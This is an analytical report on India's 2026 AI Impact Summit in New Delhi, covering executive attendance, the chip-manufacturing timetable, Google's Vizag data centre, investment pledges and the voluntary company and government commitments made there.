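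Excavators were clearing forest and farmland by October, according to *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Google expects to open the first phase in 2028, according to *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Andhra Pradesh's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, has promised to complete and inaugurate the data centre on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day, according to *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026). He probably meant the first phase, because Google plans to keep spending until 2030.

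Google does not disclose how much power individual sites use. Jeet Adani, whose family's group is helping to build this one, put its power use at "nearly 1 GW". That is about the average output of one of the six 1.2-gigawatt nuclear plants the state is planning. The hub is due to open in two years, and reactors take far longer than that to build. Google has promised to pay for dedicated transmission lines, add clean energy to the local grid and fund battery storage with the regional electricity distributor.

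Water is also scarce, and Google chose air cooling because its own assessment found pressure on the local watershed, its regional infrastructure head, Alexander Smith, told AFP in The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026). Air cooling should save a lot of water, although it generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Smith also said that by 2030 Google would replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes. But that target covers all its operations, so meeting it would not by itself guarantee that water is replenished in Vizag.

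Many residents oppose the project, and activists want a moratorium on new data centres in the state until independent studies of their effects are published. Chandala Sadamma, a farmer who received more than $82,000 for two acres of mango and cashew trees, told AFP that a company had taken the land "without showing any respect". At the same price per acre, all 600 acres would cost about $25 million, less than 0.2% of Google's budget, so there would be plenty of room to treat people like her more generously.

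Google will use the hub for its own products, including Search, YouTube and Gemini, and for cloud customers. Smith told Dhruvaraj that more computing power would also help Indian developers, and mentioned Sarvam AI's work with Google's Gemma models. Sarvam is one of the companies building India's sovereign models, so India's sovereign AI effort partly relies on Google.

### Krishna and IBM's role

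Vaishnaw's post about Krishna said little more than that they had met. According to The Tribune, ANI added that collaboration with IBM would strengthen India's work on advanced chips, "including 7 nm and 2 nm", and help train more semiconductor engineers. It mentioned no contract, factory or sum of money.

Krishna's public remarks in Davos were closer to Vaishnaw's views than those of Hassabis or Kaplan, who had both advised India to build applications on existing models. Krishna urged Indian entrepreneurs to develop chips and models as well as applications, to give India more "AI sovereignty". He also said that smaller, specialised models made up nearly 95% of consumption, according to The Free Press Journal's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Calls For India’s AI Sovereignty At Davos* (2026). Vaishnaw had told his panel that small models could do 95% of the work, which is a claim about capability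 rather than current use. The two figures may not be independent. IBM sells small models to businesses, so Krishna also had a commercial reason to make his claim.

IBM no longer runs large chip factories. It researches manufacturing methods and works with companies that want to use them, such as the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus. IBM (2021) unveiled what it called the world's first 2-nanometre chip technology, so it has relevant knowledge to offer India. But another company would have to build and run the factory.

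It is unclear whether Krishna attended the summit. The Statesman (2026) names Pichai, Altman, Wang and Amodei among the executives photographed with Modi. It does not name Krishna, but its list is incomplete.

### What 28, 7 and 3 nanometres mean

A chip is a piece of silicon covered with transistors, tiny electrical switches. A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre. Figures such as 90nm once roughly matched the size of part of a transistor, but they are now names for manufacturing generations, and most parts of a "3nm" transistor are much larger than 3 nanometres. A smaller number still means more transistors fit into the same area and each uses less energy. These gains matter a great deal for AI because a data centre may run many thousands of processors day and night.

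In Davos, Vaishnaw said India would master 28nm first, then reach 7nm by 2030 and 3nm by 2032, working with partners including IBM, according to The Free Press Journal. EconoTimes' *Modi Cites 325-Plus Student Chip Designs* (2026) points out that the published timetable gives no date for making 2nm chips, so ANI may have meant research or training with IBM when it mentioned 2nm.

| Generation | Typical uses | India's plan for making it |
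|---|---|---|
| 90nm | Industrial equipment and simpler car chips | First large factory, from 2028 |
| 28nm | Phones, telecoms equipment, consumer electronics and cars | Same factory, after older generations |
| 7nm | Leading phone and AI processors of around 2018–2020 | 2030 |
| 3nm | Recent high-end phones, laptops and AI processors | 2032 |
| 2nm | The newest processors | No date |

Vaishnaw wanted to start with older chips because about 75% of the world's chips, by volume, are between 28nm and 90nm. Electric cars, railways, telecoms equipment and weapons all use them. They are a sensible starting point for a newcomer because the methods are well known and the factories cost less. But they account for a smaller share of revenue than of volume. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, earns most of its revenue at 5nm and below. India's first factory also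 won't be able to make competitive AI processors for data centres in places like Vizag.

### From 28nm to 7nm in two years?

The 2030 date looks very unlikely for commercial production. Tata Electronics is building India's first large chip factory at Dholera in Gujarat with PSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. In July Bloomberg reported that the factory would begin mainly with 90nm chips, although Tata had publicly promised to start at 28nm. 凤凰网's *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Bloomberg report, includes Tata's reply that it had always planned to begin with 55nm and 90nm. That reply seems inconsistent with Tata's annual report, in which the chairman wrote that the company had chosen to start its chipmaking at 28nm.

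The factory is also behind schedule, as Tata had aimed to start commercial production by the end of 2026, but Vaishnaw said in July that it would start in mid-2028. He has kept an empty nail on his office wall for the first wafer, a silicon disc that is cut into chips, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026).

Even if Dholera made 28nm chips from its first day, India would have about two years to reach 7nm. TSMC took roughly seven years to go from 28nm to 7nm, from 2011 to 2018, and another four to reach 3nm. A newcomer can move faster by licensing existing methods, and IBM could help most with this. But PSMC says 28nm is the most advanced generation in its partnership with Tata, and no company seems to have publicly committed to building a 7nm factory in India.

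Independent analysts are more cautious than the minister. Equirus Securities, a brokerage, says India is now focused on 28nm to 110nm chips and packaging, and expects the industry to take 20 years to build. It also warns that India imports more than 90% of its chipmaking equipment, according to ANI's *India moves beyond chip design to semiconductor manufacturing* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, also sees the choice of 90nm as a sign of how far India has to go.

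India has made faster progress with other kinds of plant. Vaishnaw said around the time of Davos that four would start commercial production in 2026, and by mid-September five of the 12 approved units were producing, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026). With Dholera still unfinished, most of the five presumably package and test chips rather than make wafers. This work is useful and creates jobs, but engineers learn little from it about making transistors at 7nm.

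India's strength in chips is design. By industry estimates, it has nearly 20% of the world's chip designers, and some of them already work on 3nm chips that factories abroad will make. Students mostly design for much older technology. By August, the government's training programme had sent 254 designs for manufacture, 175 of them at 180nm in an Indian laboratory. IBM could help with this training well before India has an advanced factory.

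In July the government approved a second chip programme worth 1.275 trillion rupees, about $13.3 billion. *India's Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (Yadav, 2026) reports that S. Krishnan said it would support four or five more chip factories, and that skills and research remain important gaps. The programme is only about a quarter larger than the $10.7 billion planned for the Dholera factory, and it also has to cover design, equipment and materials. For India to have a 3nm factory by 2032, private investors would have to contribute heavily. In September Vaishnaw said the government had designed its chip programme around a 20-year roadmap, which is more plausible than the dates he gave in Davos.

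## Executives courted by other routes: Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Gates Foundation

India also wanted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Bill Gates at the summit. News reports of Vaishnaw's private meetings in Davos mention none of them. Amodei and Smith came to New Delhi, but Huang and Gates cancelled.

Amodei and Huang were both in Davos that week, so the minister could have met them. Outlook Business' *AI Takes Centre Stage at Davos 2026 as Leaders Debate Its Future* (2026) reports that Amodei shared a panel with Hassabis. He argued there against exporting advanced AI chips to geopolitical rivals, comparing such exports to "selling nuclear weapons". Huang described AI as a "five-layer cake" that still needed trillions of dollars of infrastructure. He expected the economic benefit to come at the top layer, where industries such as healthcare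 and manufacturing use AI.

Vaishnaw was making a very similar argument in Davos. India also needed more GPUs, and Nvidia is the leading supplier, so Huang would have been an obvious person to meet. But there seems to be no public account of a private meeting with Amodei, and reports of the minister's other meetings don't mention Huang. Vaishnaw posted about several of the executives he met, so he would probably have publicised meetings with these two as well. A brief or informal conversation could still have gone unreported.

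### The February guest lists

By early February the organisers were listing guests on the summit's website, and newspapers reprinted selections. Gates, Huang, Amodei and Smith were among the 20 names in the Free Press Journal and in a shorter selection that Business Today published on 10 February. Four days later, ETV Bharat's *India AI Summit 2026* (2026) printed what it called the complete list of confirmed key attendees, about 130 executives and academics.

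The list was a good guide to the most famous guests, except for Huang and Gates. The other ten of the first 12 people on it spoke at Modi's CEO roundtable on 19 February, according to Digital Watch's list of speakers.

Of the five executives Vaishnaw met in Davos, only Hassabis was on ETV Bharat's list. The list was incomplete, since it also left out OpenAI's Lehane, who spoke at the summit. It included IBM's chief legal officer, its head for Asia Pacific and EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa), and its managing director for India and South Asia, but not Arvind Krishna, the chief executive whom Vaishnaw had met. His omission makes it less likely that he attended, because organisers who wanted famous names would be unlikely to list three of his subordinates and leave him out.

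### Anthropic's earlier contacts with India

S. Krishnan named Amodei as a confirmed guest in December, but Anthropic's contacts with the Indian government went back to at least October 2025. That month Anthropic announced it would open an office in Bengaluru in early 2026, its second in Asia-Pacific after Tokyo. It said Amodei was visiting India that week to meet public officials and business partners.

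When he met Modi on 11 October, they discussed the expansion and the growing use of Anthropic's tools. Use of its programming tool, Claude Code, had increased fivefold in India since June, according to PMIndia (2025). Modi said he hoped the company would help with education, healthcare and agriculture. This account comes from the prime minister's office, but Anthropic had described the trip's purpose in much the same way before the meeting.

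Amodei therefore had access to the prime minister three months before Davos, and a meeting there with the IT minister would have added little. He and Hassabis both led AI laboratories with many users in India, were on the December list and spoke in Davos. Only Hassabis had a reported meeting with Vaishnaw, but both came to the summit. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that executives who already had business in India did not need a meeting in Davos to persuade them to attend.

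### The Bengaluru office and the Infosys agreement

Anthropic opened its office on 16 February, the first day of the summit. In its announcement, the company said India was the second-largest market for its Claude chatbot and that nearly half of Indian use was for computing and mathematical tasks. It also said its annualised revenue in India had doubled since October, but it did not disclose the amount, and doubling is easier from a small base.

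The next day Anthropic announced an agreement with Infosys to build AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for telecoms companies, banks, manufacturers and software teams. An agent might process an insurance claim or help a bank with its compliance reports. Anthropic supplies the Claude models, and Infosys contributes its knowledge of these industries and Topaz, its own set of AI services (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement did not include a contract value or a target number of clients.

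The agreement closely follows the advice of Infosys's chairman, Nandan Nilekani, that India concentrate on uses of AI. It also carries a risk for Infosys, because clients with Claude Code may need fewer of its programmers. The company would then have to find more projects or charge for something other than people's time.

Anthropic's other Indian partners were mostly companies and charities:

- **Pratham**, a large education charity, was testing a Claude-based exam practice tool with 1,500 students in 20 schools, and planned to reach 100 schools by the end of 2026.
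- **Adalat AI**, which works on access to the courts, launched a WhatsApp helpline that uses Claude to give people updates on their cases and translate legal documents. India has about 50 million pending court cases.
- **Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project** were helping Anthropic build tests of how well AI models handle Indian languages in fields such as farming and law. Anthropic had spent six months improving its training data in ten of these languages.
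- **Air India** was using Claude Code to write software.

None of the agreements was with Vaishnaw's ministry. The closest link to the central government was a server on which India's statistics ministry publishes official data for AI systems to read. The server uses a standard that Anthropic created but had since given to the Linux Foundation, and the ministry built the server with help from an Indian non-profit.

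At the roundtable on 19 February, Amodei told Modi that Anthropic would work with Indian companies and share its data on AI's economic effects to help the government shape policy. The data could be valuable to India, which has millions of people in IT services, provided they are detailed enough to show which jobs are changing.

In June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its best models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, citing national security, and Anthropic took both offline completely to make sure it complied, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls India’s AI Summit ‘disorganized’*. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security.

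This was close to the danger that Vaishnaw had played down on his Davos panel. The order covered only two models, so Indian companies could presumably keep using Anthropic's others. The interruption was also too short to test well whether India's models could take over.

### The photograph with Altman

The best-known picture of Amodei at the summit also includes Sam Altman. On 19 February, Modi invited executives on stage to mark a commitment to "inclusive and multilingual" AI. He took the hands of Altman on his left and Google's Pichai on his right, then beckoned all 13 technology leaders to raise their joined hands. Altman and Amodei, who stood next to each other, avoided touching for several seconds, then each raised a fist (O'Brien, 2026, *How Modi’s AI handholding moment backfired*).

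The video spread quickly, and Bloomberg Law's *Altman-Amodei Hand-Holding Snub Goes Viral at India AI Event* (2026) treated it as a sign of the two companies' rivalry. Altman told Moneycontrol that he "didn't know what was happening" when Modi grabbed his hand. Anthropic declined to comment.

Amodei and Altman had reasons to dislike each other. Amodei worked at OpenAI until he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Earlier in February 2026, Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements ridiculing OpenAI for putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman called Anthropic's advertisements dishonest.

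Rivalry is a more likely reason than confusion for Altman and Amodei not holding each other's hands. Altman may well have been confused at first, but Jett and Perlo note that he was holding Modi's hand and Amodei was holding the hand of the person on his other side, so both men had understood what Modi wanted them to do.

The picture was awkward for India because Modi had arranged it to show the companies standing together behind his summit. Getting both men to New Delhi was still an achievement for the organisers. A host can't expect the heads of competing companies to behave like friends, and putting another executive between the two men could have avoided the problem.

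### "Extremely disorganised"

Amodei gave his own explanation four months later, in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang posted on YouTube on 17 June. According to The Wire's transcript, he said the summit had been "extremely disorganised". He said the executives came up at the last minute, and the organisers changed the order in which they stood, took a picture and then told them all to hold hands. When Chang pointed out that everyone else had done so, Amodei replied, "I don't know what to tell you."

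Poor organisation could explain why the request surprised Amodei, and perhaps how he ended up beside Altman, but not why they were the only two who refused to hold hands. Asked in the same interview about leaving OpenAI, Amodei said that disagreements over safety had not been enough to make him go, and spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior and dishonesty", according to Kanchwala in *'India's AI Summit Was Extremely Disorganised'*. His view of the company probably made him reluctant to hold hands with its chief executive.

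The remark about the summit started a political argument in India. Amitabh Dubey, who heads research and monitoring for the opposition Congress party, shared a clip of it on X. Another Congress leader, Abhishek Singhvi, wrote that the summit had been for "Artificial Image Management". The criticism was well timed, because the government had recently been citing the summit as a reason for the world to trust India.

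Amit Malviya, who runs the information and technology department of Modi's party, the BJP, replied that Congress was circulating an edited clip to malign a "hugely successful" summit. He said Congress had left out Amodei's clarification and was trying to belittle India's achievements, Outlook India reports.

Malviya was right that Amodei had clarified his remarks and that the clarification mattered. Amodei had said that he was "not saying anything bad about India in particular" and that all international summits with heads of state were "super disorganised". But this only extended the criticism to other hosts without retracting what he had said about New Delhi, and many other attendees had made the same complaint in February.

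### Jensen Huang's cancellation

Huang's attendance had looked increasingly certain as the summit approached. In December, officials expected him but did not say he had accepted. Early in 2026, Abhishek Singh of MeitY still said only "we expect" when discussing Huang and Pichai, according to Telecomlive's *Qualcomm’s Amon, Nvidia’s Huang to attend AI Impact Summit; 50,000 visitors likely* (2026). By 6 February, newspapers listed Huang as a confirmed guest.

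Nvidia confirmed on Saturday 14 February, two days before the summit opened, that Jensen Huang would not come, according to Free Press Journal's *'He Is Unable To Travel To India At This Time'* (2026). ETV Bharat had published its list with his name on it the same day. Outlook Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Cancels India AI Summit Visit* reports that the company blamed "unforeseen circumstances" and said it remained "deeply committed" to the summit and to AI in India.

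*Bill Gates pulls out of India’s AI summit at the last minute* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Vishal Dhupar, Nvidia's managing director for South Asia, later gave illness as the reason. The two explanations are compatible, since companies are often reluctant to announce that their chief executive is ill. If he was ill, a meeting with Vaishnaw in Davos would have made no difference.

Jay Puri, an executive vice president, led Nvidia's delegation in place of its chief executive. The company still announced deals in New Delhi, Axios reported.

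India lost a keynote by one of the most famous people in the industry. It may also have lost a chance for Modi to question Nvidia directly. Nvidia's chip supply affects how quickly India can build data centres and train its own models. Digital Watch lists the heads of two other American chip companies, Micron and Qualcomm, among the speakers at the CEO roundtable, but nobody from Nvidia.

### How Bill Gates's keynote fell through

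Gates's attendance had been announced more firmly than Huang's. In December, S. Krishnan had listed him first among the confirmed guests, and Gates was due to give a keynote on 19 February.

A few weeks before the summit, the US Department of Justice released emails about contacts between Gates Foundation staff and Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in 2019. The emails suggested Gates and Epstein had met several times after Epstein's release from prison to discuss Gates's charitable plans. Gates has said their dealings were limited to his charitable work and that meeting Epstein was an error of judgment.

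On Tuesday 17 February, Priyanka Chaturvedi, a deputy leader of the opposition party Shiv Sena (UBT), posted screenshots showing that Gates's name was no longer on the list of key attendees on the summit's website. She praised the IT ministry for removing it, according to AI Magazine's *What's the Aim of the AI Impact Summit and Who's Attending?* (2026).

The foundation nevertheless insisted he was coming. AI Magazine dates this to Wednesday, while Angelo (2026) says the foundation had confirmed his attendance "as recently as Tuesday". It may have said so on both days.

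On Thursday morning, hours before Gates was due to speak, the foundation announced that he would not. It said the decision came "after careful consideration" and was meant to keep the focus on the summit's "key priorities", according to The Wire. Ankur Vora, who runs the foundation's offices in Africa and India, represented it instead. The foundation also said it remained committed to its work on health and development in India.

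The statement does not mention Epstein, but it is hard to think of another reason why a speech by Gates would have distracted from the summit. It is less clear whether the Indian government asked him to withdraw. Particle.news' *Bill Gates Withdraws From India AI Summit Keynote at Last Minute*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, says government sources were worried that he would overshadow the event, but that a senior IT ministry official denied the government had pressured him.

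Both could be true, since officials might have hoped that Gates would stay away without telling him. But someone removed his name from the website at least a day before he withdrew, while his foundation was still saying that he would speak. If the organisers did that deliberately, they were at least preparing for his absence, and Gates's staff would have noticed the hint. A nervous official could also have removed the name without consulting anyone.

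Either way, the delay made things worse. If Gates had withdrawn in early February, when the emails were already public, the organisers could have replaced him quietly. He instead withdrew on the morning of his speech, which made his absence a major story on the summit's most important day. The organisers had kept him at the top of their lists until the week before.

### Brad Smith of Microsoft

Smith spoke with Vaishnaw publicly in Davos, on the panel of 20 January, but there seems to be no report of a private meeting between them. Smith was not among the guests named in December. Singh said in the interview in which he discussed Huang that the ministry had confirmations from Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and added, "I think Brad Smith (Microsoft) is coming." It is not clear whether Singh said this before or after Davos. If it was before, Smith had probably accepted before the panel.

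Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was not on ETV Bharat's list, so India seems to have attracted the company's second-best-known executive, Brad Smith. Smith may have suited a meeting of governments better, since he has handled Microsoft's legal and political affairs for many years. Microsoft also had its large investment pledge to discuss with India.

At Modi's roundtable, Smith again supported agreements against digital cut-offs, as he had in Davos. He said India and the United States should set an example by protecting each country's control over its own digital affairs while letting technology services cross borders freely. Microsoft would benefit from such an arrangement, because foreign governments that fear a cut-off may buy from local suppliers instead. India would also benefit if the agreement were binding. The American order against Anthropic four months later showed that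 Washington was willing to restrict even friendly countries, and that a company's assurances offer little protection without its government's.

### The other executives named in December

S. Krishnan's confirmations were more reliable than the names from unnamed sources. At least five of the seven guests he confirmed came: Hassabis, Amodei and the heads of Adobe, Qualcomm and FedEx. Gates withdrew, and there is no sign that Marc Benioff of Salesforce attended. Of the three executives PTI's sources expected, only Altman appears to have come.

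Benioff's case attracted much less attention than Gates's or Huang's. By 14 February the published list had replaced him with the head of Salesforce's Indian business. The same was true of Lip-Bu Tan of Intel, although nobody had announced him as confirmed. Neither man was among the speakers at the roundtable. They could have attended without speaking, but chief executives of large American companies don't often travel to India only to listen.

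Entrepreneur India's *Global Tech Leaders Eye India as USD 67.5 Bn AI Investment Looms* (2026) lists the heads of Adobe and FedEx among a delegation of 120 American executives who arrived for the summit. The table compares the five remaining names from December with ETV Bharat's list and the speakers at the roundtable.

| Executive | December 2025 | 14 February 2026 | At the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
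| Shantanu Narayen, Adobe | Confirmed | Listed | Yes, spoke at the roundtable |
| Marc Benioff, Salesforce | Confirmed | Not listed; head of Salesforce India listed | No sign of him |
| Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm | Confirmed | Listed | Yes, spoke at the roundtable |
| Raj Subramaniam, FedEx | Confirmed | Listed, with his name misspelt | Yes, spoke at the roundtable |
| Lip-Bu Tan, Intel | Expected, according to unnamed sources | Not listed; head of Intel's India region listed | No sign of him |

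## What the executives' presence brought to the summit

Most of the executives India wanted came to New Delhi and helped make the summit a large and widely reported event. It is harder to credit them with the money announced there, because most of it came from two Indian groups. They also promised very little on wider access to computing power, models and data, the aim Indian officials talked about most.

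### Attendance against the January forecast

On 30 January the organisers forecast 15 heads of state or government, more than 40 ministers, over 100 chief executives and other senior executives, and over 100 academics, according to LexisNexis. More national leaders came than forecast. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts 22. The government magazine *New India Samachar* (2026) reports more than 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and 500 "global AI leaders".

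The magazine's numbers may reflect expected rather than actual attendance. An official release from the summit's opening day, reproduced as *Over 20 Heads of State, 60 Ministers, and 500 Global AI Leaders* (2026), had already given the same three figures as a forecast. According to the release, the 500 included academics, researchers and philanthropic organisations, so the figure is a poor guide to how many company heads attended.

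Other counts of the business guests differ widely. The consultancy DGA Group's review, *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), reports more than 100 top-level executives from major global companies, while India Today NE reports more than 40 global chief executives. Both could be right, because a company has several top-level executives but usually only one chief executive.

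| | Forecast, 30 January | Official figure | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of state or government | 15 | More than 20 | 22 |
| Ministers | More than 40 | 60 | More than 50 |
| Executives | More than 100 | No separate figure | More than 40 chief executives; more than 100 top-level executives |
| Academics | More than 100 | No separate figure | None found |

In December, S. Krishnan said that about 50 chief executives and founders had confirmed, and he expected the number to rise substantially after the holidays. If only about 40 global chief executives came, that rise may not have happened. The comparison is rough because his figure included founders, but the attendance figures are poor evidence that recruiting in January brought in many more company heads.

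People at the summit told Jett and Perlo that it was open to far more of the public than earlier summits but had fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy. Neither the United States nor China sent its head of state, and the event coincided with the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday. DGA Group noted that Chinese companies, which lead in open-source models, were absent. That was a gap in a summit about access, since poorer countries can adapt such models cheaply.

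Many members of the public attended the summit. Vaishnaw claimed more than 500,000 visitors, and Singh and colleagues put the number at about 600,000. Reported registrations range from 250,000 to 300,000. The higher figures may count repeat visits.

The crowds caused some of the summit's worst publicity. Visitors complained of overcrowding, long queues, visa problems and traffic, and AI Magazine mentioned reports of stolen products. The organisers also reportedly told an Indian university to leave after a staff member passed off a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree as the university's own. Jett and Perlo report that, according to the opposition Congress party, Vaishnaw had shared the false story and then deleted his post. It was an embarrassing mistake for a minister promoting Indian-made technology.

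### Who promised the $250 billion?

At the closing press conference on 20 February, Vaishnaw said that companies had pledged more than $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion in venture capital (News On AIR, 2026). The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026) reports that his ministry later gave a total of over $200 billion. That total covers infrastructure, models, hardware and applications, so it should be larger than a figure for infrastructure alone. There seems to be no public list of pledges that would explain the difference.

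The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the summit, lists the main commercial announcements. These are the largest with a stated price, along with two smaller foreign ones:

| Company | Sum | Based in | New at the summit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $110 billion over seven years | India | Yes |
| Adani | $100 billion by 2035 | India | Yes, but it builds on existing projects |
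| Microsoft | $50 billion by 2030, across the Global South | United States | No |
| Google | $15 billion by 2030 | United States | No, announced in October 2025 |
| Yotta, using Nvidia chips | $2–3 billion | India | Yes |
| Investors in Neysa, led by Blackstone | $600 million | Mixed, with an American lead | Yes |
| Qualcomm Ventures | $150 million | United States | Yes |

Reliance and Adani account for $210 billion, or 84% of Vaishnaw's infrastructure total. The new foreign-led pledges in the table total only $750 million, including Qualcomm's, which is for start-ups. The table leaves out deals without a firm price, such as OpenAI's agreement with TCS and a supercomputer planned by the Emirati company G42, which The Asia Group estimates will cost several billion dollars. Foreign investors were more important in venture capital, where two American firms, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, announced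 a combined $15 billion.

Among the companies whose executives Vaishnaw met in Davos, only Google had a large sum in the table, and that money was not new. Microsoft's figure is an even poorer measure of what India gained because it covers many countries. Microsoft had already committed $17.5 billion of it to India in 2025, according to Nolan.

Some of the money may also be counted twice. AdaniConneX, Adani's data centre business, is helping to build Google's hub in Vizag, and The Asia Group notes that Adani's plan builds on its existing campus partnerships with Google and Microsoft. If Adani spent $2 billion on buildings in Vizag and Google repaid it in rent out of its $15 billion pledge, India would get $2 billion worth of buildings, but adding the two companies' pledges would count $4 billion. Neither company has published a breakdown of its pledge that would show the overlap.

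The timing is also a problem, because Vaishnaw's forecast requires companies to spend much faster than their own timetables suggest. Nolan reports that he expected more than $200 billion of investment over the next two years. If Reliance and Adani spread their spending evenly, they would invest about $26 billion a year between them, or a little over $50 billion in two years. Adding everything Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised by 2030, including Microsoft's money for other countries, would bring the total to only about $150 billion.

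Reliance plans to start fairly small, opening 120 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. Singh and colleagues estimate that data centres in India cost $7 per watt to build, so this would cost about $840 million, less than 1% of Reliance's pledge. Chips and power plants would add to that. Even the full $26 billion a year is about 4% of the $630 billion that American technology giants expected to spend in 2026, a comparison Jett and Perlo suggest.

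Companies had other reasons to invest besides the summit. Building costs in India are among the lowest in the world, and on 1 February the government announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres, according to the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore. The tax holiday probably matters more to these companies than the summit, but the summit may still have given them a reason to finish negotiations by a particular date.

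The public will also pay for part of this expansion. Singh and colleagues report that Indian states compete for data centres with cheap land, capital subsidies and lower electricity tariffs. They expect data centres' share of the country's electricity use to rise from under 1% to about 3% by 2030, and warn that households could pay for new power lines through higher bills. India has no binding national limits on data centres' water or power use, and developers can build them without a full environmental impact assessment. The investment could still be worthwhile, but the pledges alone don't show how much India will gain.

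### Two promises from companies and a declaration from governments

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) records. They were the AI companies' main joint contribution to the summit, and rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic signed them together. The ministry counted 13 signatories, and The Asia Group names 11 of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere from abroad, and Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket from India.

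The first commitment is about AI's economic effects. The companies agreed that before the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, they would publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems. A company could show, for example, that a growing share of requests from its Indian users involves programming. Researchers would also need employment data to tell whether anyone had lost a job. Each company can choose what to publish.

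The second commitment is to improve tests of how AI systems perform in different languages and cultures. Language models generally work best in English, and tests in other languages are often poor. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) explains why translating an English test isn't enough. Tuberculosis is common in India but much rarer in the West, so a translated medical test may not include the questions Indian patients would ask about it, and a model could pass the test but still give them bad advice.

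The companies' commitments are not binding. According to The Asia Group, they set no minimum number of languages, no required score and no penalty. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme for companies that develop advanced AI. That scheme is also voluntary, and the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the scheme's questionnaire takes three to four hours to complete.

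Bhatia and colleagues call the language commitment "a massive step forward" but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results, involve local speakers and let independent researchers do some of the testing. These additions would be useful because a company that designs, runs and marks its own test can easily choose one it will pass.

The commitments also required little new work from some signatories. Anthropic was already publishing an economic index in 2025 and working on tests in Indian languages before the summit. The commitments will have more effect if they lead companies that publish less to publish more.

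Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, said people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control over AI "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

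The companies also offered little towards the "democratising" of AI that S. Krishnan had described in December. Better performance in Hindi or Swahili would make existing products more useful, but neither commitment gives poorer countries computing power or control over a model. Another summit document, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, covers access to these resources. Twenty-five countries and international organisations endorsed it, according to Singh and colleagues, but it is voluntary, and the companies that own most of the resources have not endorsed it.

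Governments agreed on their own text, the New Delhi Declaration. Vaishnaw had 70 signatories on 20 February, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit draws $250 billion in infrastructure pledges* (2026), and the final list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris statement, endorsed the declaration, as did China and Russia. S. Krishnan had hoped for such broad agreement, but it was easier to reach because the declaration requires almost nothing. It mostly "takes note" of voluntary projects and does not contain the word "safety". DGA Group reports that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" for sharing testing tools became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations.

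### Did courting companies turn the summit into a trade show?

Alexandra Reeves Givens, who warned against "trade shows", had also attended the Bletchley Park and Paris summits. She told Axios that each summit had paid less attention to concrete results than the one before, and that nobody was making sure the results built on one another. She said the New Delhi organisers had included more people, but "voices alone aren't enough". Some policymakers told Nolan that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

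A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) argued more broadly in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, that company heads turn these summits into media events while ignoring other international forums. They added that voluntary promises "can create the illusion of progress" while the companies carry on as before. In their view India was "open for Big Tech business", and its partnerships made it a place to adapt foreign models and find users for them, with little control over the technology.

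Their best example is the Unified Payments Interface, which Vaishnaw had presented in Davos as a model for affordable AI. The system gives Indians the access he praised, with cheap, instant payments, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate it. A country can therefore build public infrastructure and give nearly everyone access to it while foreign-owned companies handle most of the business.

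There was a lot of selling in New Delhi, some of it by governments. According to DGA Group, the American delegation launched programmes at the summit to promote American AI abroad, including a new World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals.

Safety was less prominent than at earlier summits. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. According to DGA Group, side events covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but political and business leaders largely left these subjects out of their main public discussions. The official programme did include a series of sessions on international safety coordination, which ended with a discussion between ministers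 and safety experts (Digital India, 2026).

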